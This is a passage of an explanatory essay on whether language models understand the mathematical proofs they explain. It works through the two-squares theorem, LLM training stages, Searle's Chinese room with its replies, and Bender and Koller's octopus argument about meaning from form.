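# Behavioural tests for genuine understanding in language models that explain mathematical proofs

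## What is being asked, and how a language model comes to explain a proof

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text and then, in most cases, trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. When people ask them to explain mathematical proofs, the answers are often good, with correct definitions, steps in a sensible order, and a sentence or two on the idea that makes the argument work. A teacher who got such an answer from a student would normally conclude that the student understood the proof. Philosophers, computer scientists and mathematicians disagree about whether the same conclusion follows for a model, and about whether a model means anything by the words in its explanation.

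In the summer of 2026, AI models offered proofs of decades-old conjectures almost every week, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026). On September 8, OpenAI announced that its models had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). So the dispute is not about whether models can produce proofs.

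### A theorem with two proofs

A much smaller theorem is enough to make the question concrete. If x and y are each a sum of two squares of whole numbers, then so is xy. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, takes this theorem from the *Arithmetica* of the Greek mathematician Diophantus. For example, 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and their product, 65, is a sum of two squares in two different ways: 8² + 1² and 7² + 4².

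One way to prove this is to expand brackets. Let x = a² + b² and y = c² + d². Then

xy = (a² + b²)(c² + d²)

= a²c² + b²d² + a²d² + b²c²

= (a²c² − 2abcd + b²d²) + (a²d² + 2abcd + b²c²)

= (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)².

Anyone who knows school algebra can check the proof. With a = 2, b = 1, c = 3 and d = 2, the last line gives 4² + 7², and with c and d swapped it gives 1² + 8². But Avigad judges that the proof leaves the result mysterious. Subtracting 2abcd and then adding it back works, but a reader who did not already know the last line would have had no particular reason to try it.

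The other proof takes a detour through the Gaussian integers, which are the complex numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is a square root of −1. Now −1 has another square root, −i, and as far as addition and multiplication go the two are interchangeable: replace i by −i all the way through a correct calculation and the calculation stays correct. Write α′ for the conjugate of α = a + bi, that is, for a − bi. Since the replacement does no harm to a multiplication, (αβ)′ = α′β′ for any two Gaussian integers α and β. Next, define the norm of α as

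N(α) = αα′ = (a + bi)(a − bi) = a² + b².

So every norm is a sum of two squares, and every sum of two squares is a norm. And norms multiply:

N(αβ) = αβ · α′β′ = αα′ · ββ′ = N(α)N(β).

The theorem follows from this, because if x = N(α) and y = N(β), then xy = N(αβ), which is a sum of two squares.

Avigad reports that people who see the norm proof for the first time typically have an "aha" moment, and that even experts get a warm feeling from it. There are reasons for this feeling, which would be weak evidence on its own. The expressions ac − bd and ad + bc, which the expansion proof introduces without explanation, are the two parts of the product (a + bi)(c + di), so nobody has to guess them. The norm proof also explains the two ways of writing 65. Multiplying 2 + i by 3 + 2i gives 4 + 7i, and replacing 3 + 2i by its conjugate, which has the same norm, gives 8 − i. The same argument, with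 a square root of −2 in place of i, shows that a product of two numbers of the form a² + 2b² is again of that form. Number systems that extend the integers, and the symmetries of those systems, are basic to number theory today, so a reader of the norm proof has learned part of a much larger subject.

The philosopher Mark Steiner distinguished explanatory proofs from non-explanatory ones, and philosophers have argued since about what the difference is. Henri Poincaré had earlier written that most readers want to know not only that the steps are correct but also why they "are linked together in one order rather than in another". The expansion proof does badly by that standard.

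Both of these proofs are informal. They use ordinary language and familiar notation, and they rely on the reader to fill gaps. For example, the step from αβ · α′β′ to αα′ · ββ′ reorders the factors without explaining why that is allowed. A formal proof has no such gaps. It uses a formal language with fixed rules, so that a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, can check every step. On what Avigad describes as the standard view, an informal proof is correct if and only if it gives proper warrant for the existence of a formal one. But formal proofs can be extremely long, and many authors have remarked that they do not convey the same understanding. Landymore reported in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that people can hardly read the Lean proof of the hypothesis. A proof assistant can therefore determine whether a proof is correct without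 showing whether any person or machine has understood it.

### What there is to understand

Suppose a model gives the norm proof correctly, with a good paragraph on why it works. Saying that the model understands could mean that it grasps what the words "square", "product" and "norm" mean. It could also mean that the model grasps how each step of the proof follows and what each step is for, or that it grasps why the theorem is true. The norm proof, unlike the expansion proof, seems to show why the theorem is true.

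People often have one of these without another. A ten-year-old can understand what the theorem states, and test it on 5 and 13, without any idea of how to prove it. A student can verify the expansion proof line by line and still wonder why the result holds. Avigad notes that mathematicians, too, often feel that they have verified a proof without fully understanding it, and argues that what they lack is a set of abilities. But a person who can explain well why the theorem is true almost always knows what "square" means. Some philosophers think that a language model can give such an explanation without knowing what the word means. A teacher who infers understanding from a student's good explanation assumes that the student knows what the words mean, which is usually a safe assumption.

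Philosophers call the property of being about something *intentionality* (the word has no special connection to intending to do things). A belief about prime numbers has it, and so do thoughts about Manhattan or even Harry Potter, two examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. Intentionality is *original* if a system has it in its own right, and *derived* if it comes from the people who use or interpret the system. A printed page with "65 = 8² + 1²" on it is about the number 65 only because people write and read such marks in a certain way. The thought of the person who wrote the line seems to be about 65 whether or not anybody interprets it. Hardly anyone would deny that a model's explanation has derived intentionality, since people read it and learn something about norms. The dispute is about original intentionality.

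Understanding is not obviously the same thing as consciousness. The "aha" at the norm proof is an experience, but a mathematician who understands the proof still understands it while asleep or thinking about something else. Some philosophers, including John Searle in his later work, do tie understanding closely to consciousness. Those who don't, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, can hold that running a program might produce understanding without consciousness, and that a robot might be about as conscious as a dog yet understand no language. On this view, evidence that a model understands a proof is not evidence that it feels anything, and a model that feels nothing might still understand the proof.

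A test is *behavioural* if it judges a system only by its responses to inputs that the examiner chooses. A written exam is behavioural, and so is an oral exam with difficult follow-up questions, or a request to find a mistake that the examiner has deliberately put in a proof. A test is not behavioural if the examiner also inspects the activity inside the network or asks how its developers trained it. Alan Turing proposed the best-known behavioural test in 1950, suggesting that a computer should count as intelligent if it can pass for a human in typed conversation. A test of whether a system understands a proof is narrower and does not require the system to pass for human.

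One good explanation is weak evidence of understanding, even by behavioural standards. It is a single output for a single input, and for a theorem as old as this one, many textbooks already contain such an explanation. The strength of the evidence depends on where the model's explanation came from.

### From predicting text to explaining a proof

Everything a language model reads or writes consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are a single token, but other languages need more tokens per word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) shows a twelve-word German title that takes 27 tokens. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of perhaps a thousand numbers), passes the sequence of vectors through its layers, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula then converts the scores into probabilities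 by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

In the textbook's toy example, which allows only four possible continuations, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. If it picked "all", the next round gives "the" a probability of 0.77. This repeats until the software picks a special token that marks the end of the response. The model generates an explanation of the two-squares theorem the same way, a word or symbol at a time, and each new token depends on the question and all of the explanation so far.

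The network starts with random weights (the numbers inside it that training adjusts), so its probabilities are useless at first. Training by *next-token prediction* improves them using only text. At every position, the model assigns its probabilities, and the training program compares them with the token that actually comes next. The penalty at that position, the *loss*, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Jurafsky and Martin derive this from a more general measure, the cross-entropy, which adds up a term for every token in the vocabulary. Every term except the one for the correct token is multiplied by zero, so only that term remains. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.44 for the correct token gives a loss of about 0.82, a probability of 0.08 gives about 2.53, and a probability of 1 gives zero.

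For a whole text with the tokens w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, the loss is the sum

L = −[log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)],

where the bar means "given that these tokens came before". (Jurafsky and Martin divide by the number of tokens, which changes the scale and not the aim.) The sum is less arbitrary than it looks. By the chain rule of probability, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, set out, the product of these conditional probabilities is the probability of the text as a whole. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. So a model with a low loss on a text is simply a model that finds the text, taken all together, probable.

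After each batch of text, the training program shifts the model's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For each prediction, the program always gives the model the true preceding text as context, rather than the model's own earlier guesses. Llama 3.1 405B, an openly released model, has 405 billion weights, and its developers trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens.

Suppose the expansion proof is somewhere in those trillions. The model's loss on it depends only on the probability the model gives to each next symbol, and the loss is low when those probabilities are high. Whether the next line is true doesn't matter, so if the textbook has a misprint, the model is trained to predict the misprint. Nor does it matter whether the network arrives at its probabilities by recalling a hundred copies of the proof or by something that amounts to doing the algebra. Prediction can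 still teach more than phrasing. Jurafsky and Martin observe that a model can pick up some arithmetic from having to predict the last word of "The square root of 4 is 2", and there is a great deal of mathematics on the web.

Developers call this stage pretraining, and a model that has only been pretrained is not good at explaining things. When a user asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, it replied, "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." That reply is a plausible continuation of the text but useless as an answer.

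So developers add *post-training*. It usually begins with instruction tuning, which is still next-token prediction, but on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses, and with the loss computed only on the responses. Preference alignment comes next. A person or another model compares two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less probable. The preferred response can be false. In one example that Jurafsky and Martin reprint, someone asks whether ketchup is a smoothie, and the preferred response is that Americans call all processed food in bottles "smoothies".

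The last stage is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and mathematics is the standard case. The model writes an attempt at a problem, and a checking program, the verifier, returns a reward (+1 or −1 in the version van Duijn and colleagues describe). In one common method, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and training makes those with higher rewards than the others more likely.

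After this stage, a model still produces a probability for each possible next token, and Jurafsky and Martin insist that answering a question is token prediction like everything else. But the remark that a language model "only predicts the next word" is now wrong about what training rewards. In pretraining, the target is whatever a human author wrote next, so a probability of 0.44 for "all" estimates how often "all" would follow in human text. Reinforcement learning instead makes a token more probable when attempts containing it end in right answers, so it can reinforce a line of reasoning that no person ever wrote down, if that reasoning leads to right answers.

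It is not known how much each stage of training contributes to a model's mathematical skill. Van Duijn and colleagues consider it an open question whether the knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, with post-training only finding a good way to bring it out, and the companies behind the leading models publish few details of how they train them. In the textbook version of the process, the verifier checks whether an answer is correct, but not whether the accompanying paragraph shows why norms multiply. The model learns to explain from the proofs and lectures in its pretraining text and from raters' preferences between explanations.

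## Searle's view: no behaviour is enough for understanding

Suppose a model could answer every question about the two-squares theorem as well as a number theorist. The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) held that this would still not show that the model understood anything. His argument predates today's language models by decades, and he aimed it at a much simpler program.

### A man in a room

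In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, though this is not stated in the story, because the programmers had given it general information about restaurants. Some people in the field held that such a program literally understood the story. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used the term *strong AI* for the general claim that a computer with the right program has a mind and understands things in the same sense as people do. He did not object to *weak AI*, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

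Searle tested strong AI by imagining himself doing the computer's job. He knows no Chinese and is locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. People outside pass in two more batches, along with rules in English for matching the symbols of one batch with those of another by shape alone. The rules tell him which symbols to pass back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the second batch a story, the third batch questions, and the symbols he passes back answers. The rules are so good that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English. To a reader outside, his answers in both languages are equally good, but he understands only the English stories.

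Searle's argument relies heavily on the comparison with English. Critics had told him that understanding comes in degrees and kinds, and he agreed, since he understood French less well than English and German less well still. But he needed only one clear case of understanding and one clear case without it, and the room has both, because he understands English and no Chinese. Unlike his partial understanding of German, he wrote, the computer's understanding is "zero."

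The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the narrow version of the argument in three lines:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

Much of the dispute since 1980 has been about whether the program in Searle's Chinese room is run by the man alone or by the man together with the rules and the paper.

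### The premises

Searle later restated the argument without the room, first in a book of 1984 and then, for a wider public, as Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* In this form it has three premises:

1. Programs are formal. They consist of rules for handling symbols by their form alone, which is to say that they have syntax.
2. Human minds have contents. Thoughts are about things, which is to say that they have semantics.
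3. Syntax is not the same thing as semantics, and it is not enough to produce semantics.

He concludes from these premises that no program is enough to produce a mind. The thought experiment is meant to support premise 3 by describing a man who has all the syntax but no semantics.

But Searle also says that premise 3 is "at one level" true by definition, and later in the same article he calls it a logical truth. This is hard to reconcile with using the room to support the premise, since the room would merely illustrate something already true by definition. If the premise isn't true by definition, the room does count as evidence, but that evidence is one person's judgement about one imaginary case.

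The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland pressed this point in the same issue of *Scientific American*, arguing in *Could a Machine Think?* (Churchland and Churchland, 1990) that premise 3 is so close to the conclusion that it begs the question. They parodied Searle's argument by imagining a critic of James Clerk Maxwell's proposal, made in the 1860s, that light is electromagnetic waves. The critic objects that forces are not enough to produce luminance, and tries to prove it by waving a magnet in a dark room. According to Maxwell the magnet makes waves, yet the room stays dark. Maxwell was still right. The room stays dark because the magnet moves too slowly, by a factor of about 10¹⁵, to make visible waves.

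Searle replied that the cases are different because research could uncover the physical explanation of light, but symbols as such have no physical powers to uncover. Symbols also have no meaning of their own, so nothing in them makes any one reading right. In the room, he might read the Chinese symbols as moves in a chess game, and somebody at the window might read them as stock-market predictions.

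The problem with this reply is that a running computer is a physical thing. The philosopher David Chalmers made the point with another parody, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. Searle can answer that strong AI, as he defines it, makes the hardware irrelevant. His reply works against that doctrine, but less well against the view that a physical machine understands because of how the program organises it.

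### Causal powers

If running a program doesn't produce understanding, something else about people must. Searle took it as an empirical fact that processes in the brain produce intentionality, and he compared this to photosynthesis and milk production. He argued that anything else with a mind must therefore have causal powers equal to the brain's. He denied that only brains can think, though people sometimes read him that way. Martians with a different chemistry might think, and so might an artefact, possibly even one made of silicon. But he held that no artefact could think just because it runs a certain program.

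Searle thought that a computer simulating understanding does not understand, just as a simulated fire burns nothing down and a simulated rainstorm gets nobody wet. He applied this to arithmetic as much as to love or pain. In his view, a computer that prints "4" when someone types "2 plus 2 equals?" does not know that "4" means 4.

Arithmetic is an awkward example for Searle, though, because a simulated calculation of 2 + 2 does give 4, whereas a simulated storm is not a storm. Likewise, if a computer simulated a mathematician writing out the norm proof, the printout would be a proof. Simulating some things therefore produces the real thing, and the dispute is over whether understanding is one of them. Searle replies that his desk adding machine can calculate but has no intentionality. On this view, the printout, like a page of a textbook, is a proof only because people read it as one.

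Searle never specified which of the brain's causal powers matter. Churchland and Churchland remark that an artificial mind presumably doesn't need all of them, such as the power to smell bad when it rots, just as an aircraft doesn't need to lay eggs. So only the relevant powers count, and which ones are relevant is an empirical question. The way the brain organises its processing is an obvious candidate, and Searle's only reason to rule it out is premise 3.

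### The norm proof, computed by hand

Schank's program dealt with restaurants, but the room could instead contain a language model. The operator has sheets listing all the model's weights, instructions for combining them, and a table of random digits. A question about the two-squares theorem arrives as a list of token numbers. The operator does all the model's multiplications and additions by hand, uses the random digits to pick each next token from the resulting probabilities, and writes down its number. Someone outside converts the numbers into text and reads a good explanation of the norm proof.

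Searle in his room knew no Chinese, but this operator must know some mathematics, because the job requires multiplication. The numbers on the sheets, though, are weights and intermediate results, not the a, b, c and d of the theorem. The operator could do the whole job perfectly without learning that it had anything to do with squares.

A person computing a large language model's output by hand, as in Searle's room, could need millions of years to explain one proof. Each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model that uses a trillion weights for each token needs about 2 trillion operations per token. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so at one operation a second, without breaks, a single token takes about 63,000 years and an explanation of 300 tokens takes 19 million. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of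 Philosophy lists among the forerunners of Searle's room, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to each other for four hours and learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese. At one operation a second each, the same students would need about 45 years for each token of the norm proof.

Philosophers dispute whether the operator's slowness matters. Daniel Dennett argued that speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature that can't work things out in time to act on them is not intelligent in any practical sense. The luminous room suggests something similar. If a machine produces 50 tokens a second, the operator is slower by a factor of about 10¹⁴, which is close to the factor by which the magnet is too slow. Tim Maudlin disagreed with Dennett, arguing that Searle's claim is about understanding rather than speed, and that people would still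 understand their own languages even if aliens turned out to think a thousand times faster. Maudlin seems to be right at least about proofs, since a mathematician who takes ten years over a proof may well understand it better than one who takes an afternoon.

So slowness does not rule out understanding. The operator's report that he understands nothing is as believable after 63,000 years as after an hour. But the scale weakens the reader's confidence about the room as a whole, because nobody has reliable intuitions about what 2 trillion operations per token amount to. The picture of a man with a rule book hides this, because readers naturally imagine something like a tourist's phrase book.

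### The standard replies

Many critics answer that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese, and that the man is only one component, like the processor in a computer. Searle answered this *systems reply* by saying that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system, but he still wouldn't know which symbol meant hamburger. Searle concluded that the system wouldn't know either, since it would be just a part of him.

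This last step doesn't follow. As Jack Copeland pointed out, parts of the brain solve difficult equations when someone catches a cricket ball, and the catcher may know nothing about the equations. David Cole and others went further, in what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the virtual mind reply: running the program might create a second mind, distinct from both the operator and the paper. If someone asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers will not be Searle's. Similarly, the operator of the hand-computed model can't tell a visitor why norms multiply, but the visitor will get an argument about conjugates by passing the question in as tokens, so if anything there understands the proof, it isn't the operator.

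Searle replied that the only reason to believe in this second understander is that the answers are right, and whether right answers are enough is the question in dispute. Roger Penrose thought it very implausible that a person's calculations could produce an understanding that had no effect on the person's own consciousness. Searle is right that the reply gives no positive reason to think that the system understands. But he claimed a refutation, which requires showing that the program produces no understanding anywhere, and the thought experiment shows only that it produces none in the operator. This is the most serious gap in his argument, and Maudlin judged that Searle never dealt with it adequately.

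Other critics concede that the room understands nothing, but attribute this to its isolation from the world. According to the *robot reply*, a computer would attach meaning to its symbols if it controlled a body, saw hamburgers through a camera and picked them up. Searle pointed out that this reply already gives up the idea that handling symbols is enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot. The camera's signals reach him as more symbols, and some of the symbols he hands out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know where the incoming symbols come from or what the outgoing ones do. Jerry Fodor objected that a man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world, and that one link's failure does not show that all would fail. This is logically correct, but Fodor also admitted that nobody knew what the right link was, and the problem, usually called symbol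 grounding, remains.

The *brain simulator reply* imagines a program that copies every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. If the speaker understands the story, the reply goes, the program should too. Searle responded by having his man operate a huge system of water pipes, with a valve for each synapse, and found it obvious that neither the man nor the plumbing understood Chinese. This argument is weaker than the original, in which Searle could report from the inside that he understood nothing. Here he relies on a feeling that waterworks don't understand. In the best rejoinder, surgeons replace the neurons of a man called Otto one at a time with devices that do exactly what the old cells did, and Otto goes on talking as before. If he ends up meaning nothing by his words, there should be an answer to when he stopped, and it's hard to think of a good one. Language models don't copy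 anyone's brain, so the reply doesn't show that they understand. But it does show that premise 3 commits Searle to saying that even a complete simulation of a number theorist at work would not, just by running, understand the norm proof.

The last reply is the *other minds reply*. People judge that other people understand by their behaviour, so they should judge computers in the same way. Searle dismissed this, saying that his question was what people attribute to each other when they attribute understanding, not how they know it is there. The distinction is fair, but it is little help to an examiner, who has to know whether understanding is there. Searle's remarks on apes and dogs are more helpful. He wrote that people credit animals with mental states partly because the behaviour makes no sense otherwise and partly because the animals are visibly made of similar stuff. But if aliens spoke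 fluently and shared none of our biology, few people would insist on a brain scan before granting that they understood a conversation, so similar stuff can't be essential to the inference. For Searle, the crucial difference is that nobody would know beforehand that the aliens were running a program, as people do with a computer.

### When the subject is mathematics

When the room produces proofs, the robot reply changes more than any other part of the argument, because nobody can see or touch a number. A robot might learn something about "square" by arranging five pebbles into a two-by-two square and a one-by-one square, but no arrangement of pebbles is a square root of −1. The robot could draw the Gaussian integers as points on a grid, with multiplication by i as a quarter turn, but it would then have to interpret the drawing as a picture of numbers, which is the original problem. People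 think about Gaussian integers without ever having perceived one, so if a model fails to mean anything by "norm", the lack of a camera is probably not the reason.

Premise 3, on the other hand, looks more plausible for mathematics than for Chinese. Many pupils can expand (a² + b²)(c² + d²) correctly with no idea what they are doing it for. Logicians set up formal languages with rules for handling strings of symbols and supply the interpretation separately. And hardly anyone thinks that Lean understands the proofs it checks.

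Unlike the room, however, the pupil reveals her lack of understanding in her answers. She can't explain why anyone would subtract 2abcd and then add it back, or say whether something similar holds for a² + 2b². Searle needs a case in which someone calculates without understanding and their answers never reveal it, and ordinary experience with pupils doesn't supply one.

Mathematics also raises a problem for the claim that symbols that can be interpreted in several ways have no meaning of their own. The norm proof relies on i and −i being interchangeable, so the formal relations do not determine which of the two roots "i" stands for. Nothing else determines it for mathematicians either, yet nobody concludes that they fail to understand the proof. For some mathematical terms, their place in a structure may be their whole meaning. Searle could still say that grasping a structure takes more than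 manipulating symbols that have it, but the gap between syntax and semantics is smaller for "i" than for a word like "hamburger".

### A rule book that nobody wrote

Two recent papers discuss Searle's argument in relation to language models. In *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, Kim argues that the Chinese room is convincing because it assumes that somebody wrote the rules in advance, that the rules connect isolated symbols, and that nothing in the system registers what sort of material it is processing. These assumptions were fair for AI in 1980, but Kim argues that they don't fit trained networks. One network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board. Another, trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clocks, in which 9 + 5 = 2), learned a method based on Fourier transforms that no programmer had written. There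 is also some evidence that models can report on their own internal states. When a researcher at Anthropic planted concepts directly in models' internal activity, the most capable model identified them about 20 percent of the time under the best settings. Kim also cites a study that tested 21 openly available models on questions about their own linguistic knowledge and found no such privileged access to their internal states.

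Kim does not claim to refute Searle, and premise 1 still stands. The operator of the hand-computed model has the trained weights on the sheets, with whatever maps they encode, but still only multiplies and adds. Searle allowed his opponents any program they liked, so it makes no difference whether a person wrote it or training produced it. In 1990 he also considered neural networks. He imagined a gymnasium full of English speakers, each doing the work of one node, and observed that one man could carry out the same computation alone. Churchland and Churchland thought that networks escape the argument because they transform vectors and do not manipulate symbols by rules, but the arithmetic that transforms the vectors is itself a set of formal rules. The weights also usually stay fixed while a model answers, so in that respect the model is as static as the rule book.

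Kim's evidence does more to weaken the support for premise 3. The premise seems obvious to a reader who pictures only rules such as "after squiggle, write squoggle". If the sheets hold a working model of the subject, it's less obvious that they contain nothing that could constitute understanding. The same applies to the original room, because a rule book that let its user pass for a native speaker on any topic would need a great deal of internal structure. Nothing in Searle's story excluded that structure, though readers didn't imagine it.

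Kim proposes replacing the yes-or-no question with three: how well a system's internal states mirror the structure of the world, how much access it has to those states, and whether it has experiences. The room then scores high on experience, because its operator is conscious, and close to zero on the other two, from which Kim infers that experience alone is not understanding. That may be true, but the room is a poor way to show it, because the operator has the experience while the rule book lacks the structure. According to the systems reply, the operator and the system may be different candidates for understanding.

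### Understanding without consciousness

Searle later linked understanding to consciousness, holding that a state with original intentionality must be at least potentially conscious. This allows that a sleeping mathematician still understands norms, since she could wake up and think about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the 1980 argument doesn't directly support this shift.

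Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, in *Understanding without Consciousness*, reject the connection. They distinguish structural meaning, which lies in the relations between concepts, from the conscious experience of meaning. Their example is the mathematical notion of a group: a collection with an operation that combines any two members into another member and obeys a few simple rules, as addition does for the whole numbers, negative ones included. Once mathematicians had defined groups, a whole landscape of consequences was there to explore, whether or not anyone was conscious of it. A model that responds to such relations understands them, on this view, even if it experiences nothing. (They add a theory that meaning has a quantum-like structure, but say that their case does not depend on it.)

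The group example shows only that there are mathematical facts nobody is aware of. Searle could agree, since nobody has understood those facts either. There is also a tension in the paper. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi argue that a system that reproduces every behaviour associated with a mental ability should not be said to merely simulate it. Yet they agree with Searle that his original room only simulates understanding, because its rule book contains no model of meaning, even though the room also reproduces every behaviour. So they must think that understanding depends on a system's inner organisation.

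A better case against the connection between understanding and conscious experience comes from discussions of the other minds reply. Suppose someone hears "What is the sum of 5 and 7?" and answers "12", but has the conscious experience of hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. If this person kept answering sums correctly for years, it would be strange to say that they had misunderstood every one, so the experience seems to contribute nothing to their understanding.

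If understanding doesn't need consciousness, Searle's three premises could all still stand, since none of them mentions it, but the room would support premise 3 much less. Dennett suggested that Searle had confused the claim that syntax cannot yield semantics with the claim that syntax cannot yield *consciousness* of semantics. The man in the room is reporting what he is conscious of. If there can be understanding that nobody is conscious of, his report is good evidence for the second claim and hardly any for the first. Searle would then have to treat premise 3 as true by definition, which is where the Churchlands accused him of begging the question.

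### If the argument is sound

Searle designed the room so that nobody outside can tell it from a native speaker. The room would therefore pass any behavioural test that a person who understands would pass. This includes tests with harder questions or a mistake planted in the proof, because the operator handles these by following the rules as before. So if the argument is sound, no behavioural test can prove that a system understands a proof.

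Searle still accepts behaviour as some evidence of understanding. If a robot behaved just like a person, he wrote, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit it with intentionality, so long as nobody knew anything more about it. Discovering that a formal program accounts for the behaviour cancels that evidence, and an examiner testing a language model already knows that one does. A brilliant explanation of the norm proof would therefore be good evidence of understanding if it came from an unknown correspondent, but no evidence if it came from a model. A bad explanation would still count against understanding in both cases.

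The argument also doesn't prove that a machine running a language model understands nothing. Searle granted that it was logically possible for a computer to give off consciousness, as his own gave off heat and a humming noise, though he thought this scientifically out of the question. If it did happen, the hardware would be responsible, not the program, and the explanation of the norm proof would read the same with or without it. Critics find this conclusion unattractive because nobody could test for a "real" understanding that makes no difference to anything a system says or does, and it is hard to see why anyone who wants a proof explained should care about it.

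Looking inside the network would not help the examiner either. Searle's argument is against every kind of inner process that a program can specify, whereas Ned Block's imaginary machine, which finds all its replies in an enormous table, is an argument against only one kind. The operator could have computed by hand anything the examiner found in the network, even the algebra of norms step by step. For Searle, only the right causal powers would count as evidence of understanding, and he left it to neurobiologists to find out what those are.

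## The view that text alone carries no meaning

Searle's objection applies to any language model, however it was trained. Other critics make the narrower objection that a network trained only on text has had no chance to learn what the text is about, however well it predicts the next word.

### The dictionary and the octopus

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) compares learning Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary to a merry-go-round, because looking up one unknown word only leads to more of them. An adult might just manage it, as scholars have deciphered ancient scripts, by relying on a first language and knowledge of the world. Harnad thought the task impossible for a learner with no first language, and added that the whole of Chinese literature would help no more than the dictionary. A dictionary supplies only a symbol's relations to other symbols, whereas a *grounded*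 symbol is also connected to what it stands for.

Harnad proposed grounding a basic set of words in the senses and building the rest from those words. People who can recognise horses and stripes, and who learn that a zebra is a striped horse, will recognise a zebra when they first see one. He suggested using neural networks to connect names to what the senses pick out, so he did not object to neural networks as such.

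Thirty years later, the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) applied the idea to language models in *Climbing towards NLU*. In their story, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English, but he is good at statistics, and in time he learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. Then he cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. He manages small talk, and when the other islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, he can reply "Cool idea, great job!" without being found out. But when a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, he has nothing useful to send, because he doesn't know what sticks or bears are.

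The argument behind the story has three premises:

1. The meaning of an expression is a relation between its form (the marks, sounds or tokens) and something outside language, namely what speakers use the expression to communicate.
2. Next-token prediction supplies only form.
3. Form alone does not contain enough information for a learner to work out the relation.

So a system trained only by next-token prediction cannot learn meaning. Premise 3 sounds like Searle's claim about syntax and semantics, but it is about learning, not about running a program. Bender and Koller therefore expected a system trained only on form to fail any test that was sensitive enough, whereas Searle's room passes every test.

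Early results supported Bender and Koller. They asked GPT-2, a model from 2019, for help with a bear attack, and one of its suggestions began "Take one stick and punch the bear". They also had it complete "Three plus five equals" five times. It gave seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. Bender and Koller wrote that the sum was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, any pure language model. This prediction soon failed. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, list simple maths problems among the tasks GPT-3 and PaLM could solve after training on text alone.

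Bender and Koller could answer that arithmetic turned out not to need meaning. They had already said something similar about translation: if models trained without paired translations became as accurate as those trained with them, this might show, surprisingly, that accurate translation does not require understanding. But if they gave this answer after every success, their view would no longer predict that the octopus will fail any test, and that prediction is its main advantage over Searle's view.

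In 2021 Bender and other colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", which became the view's slogan. According to a 2025 book by Bender and Alex Hanna, quoted in Lupyan's *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), such systems "only manipulate the form of language, with neither understanding nor communicative intent". Lupyan calls the label an insult to the intelligence of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, who can surely tell competent language from parroting. This is a good reply to anyone who denies that models use language well, but it doesn't answer the octopus argument, which attributes the appearance of meaning to the reader's efforts. The islander makes sense of the octopus's messages because she assumes that somebody meant something by them, and ChatGPT's users could be doing the same.

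*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still teaches that text, like other symbols, is ungrounded. But Bender and Koller said their argument applies only to systems trained only to predict strings, not to systems whose training includes further information about meaning. Post-training may include such information, so premise 2 needs a separate defence for the models people use today.

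### What text supplies for "prime" and "norm"

The octopus has trouble with messages about coconuts and bears, but it's less clear what he would be missing if the islanders discussed number theory. Bender and Koller allow that people can communicate about abstract worlds, such as bank accounts, and they require only that a sentence's standing meaning have an interpretation, such as a way to test the sentence for truth. An octopus could test "7 is prime" by dividing 7 by 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and finding a remainder each time.

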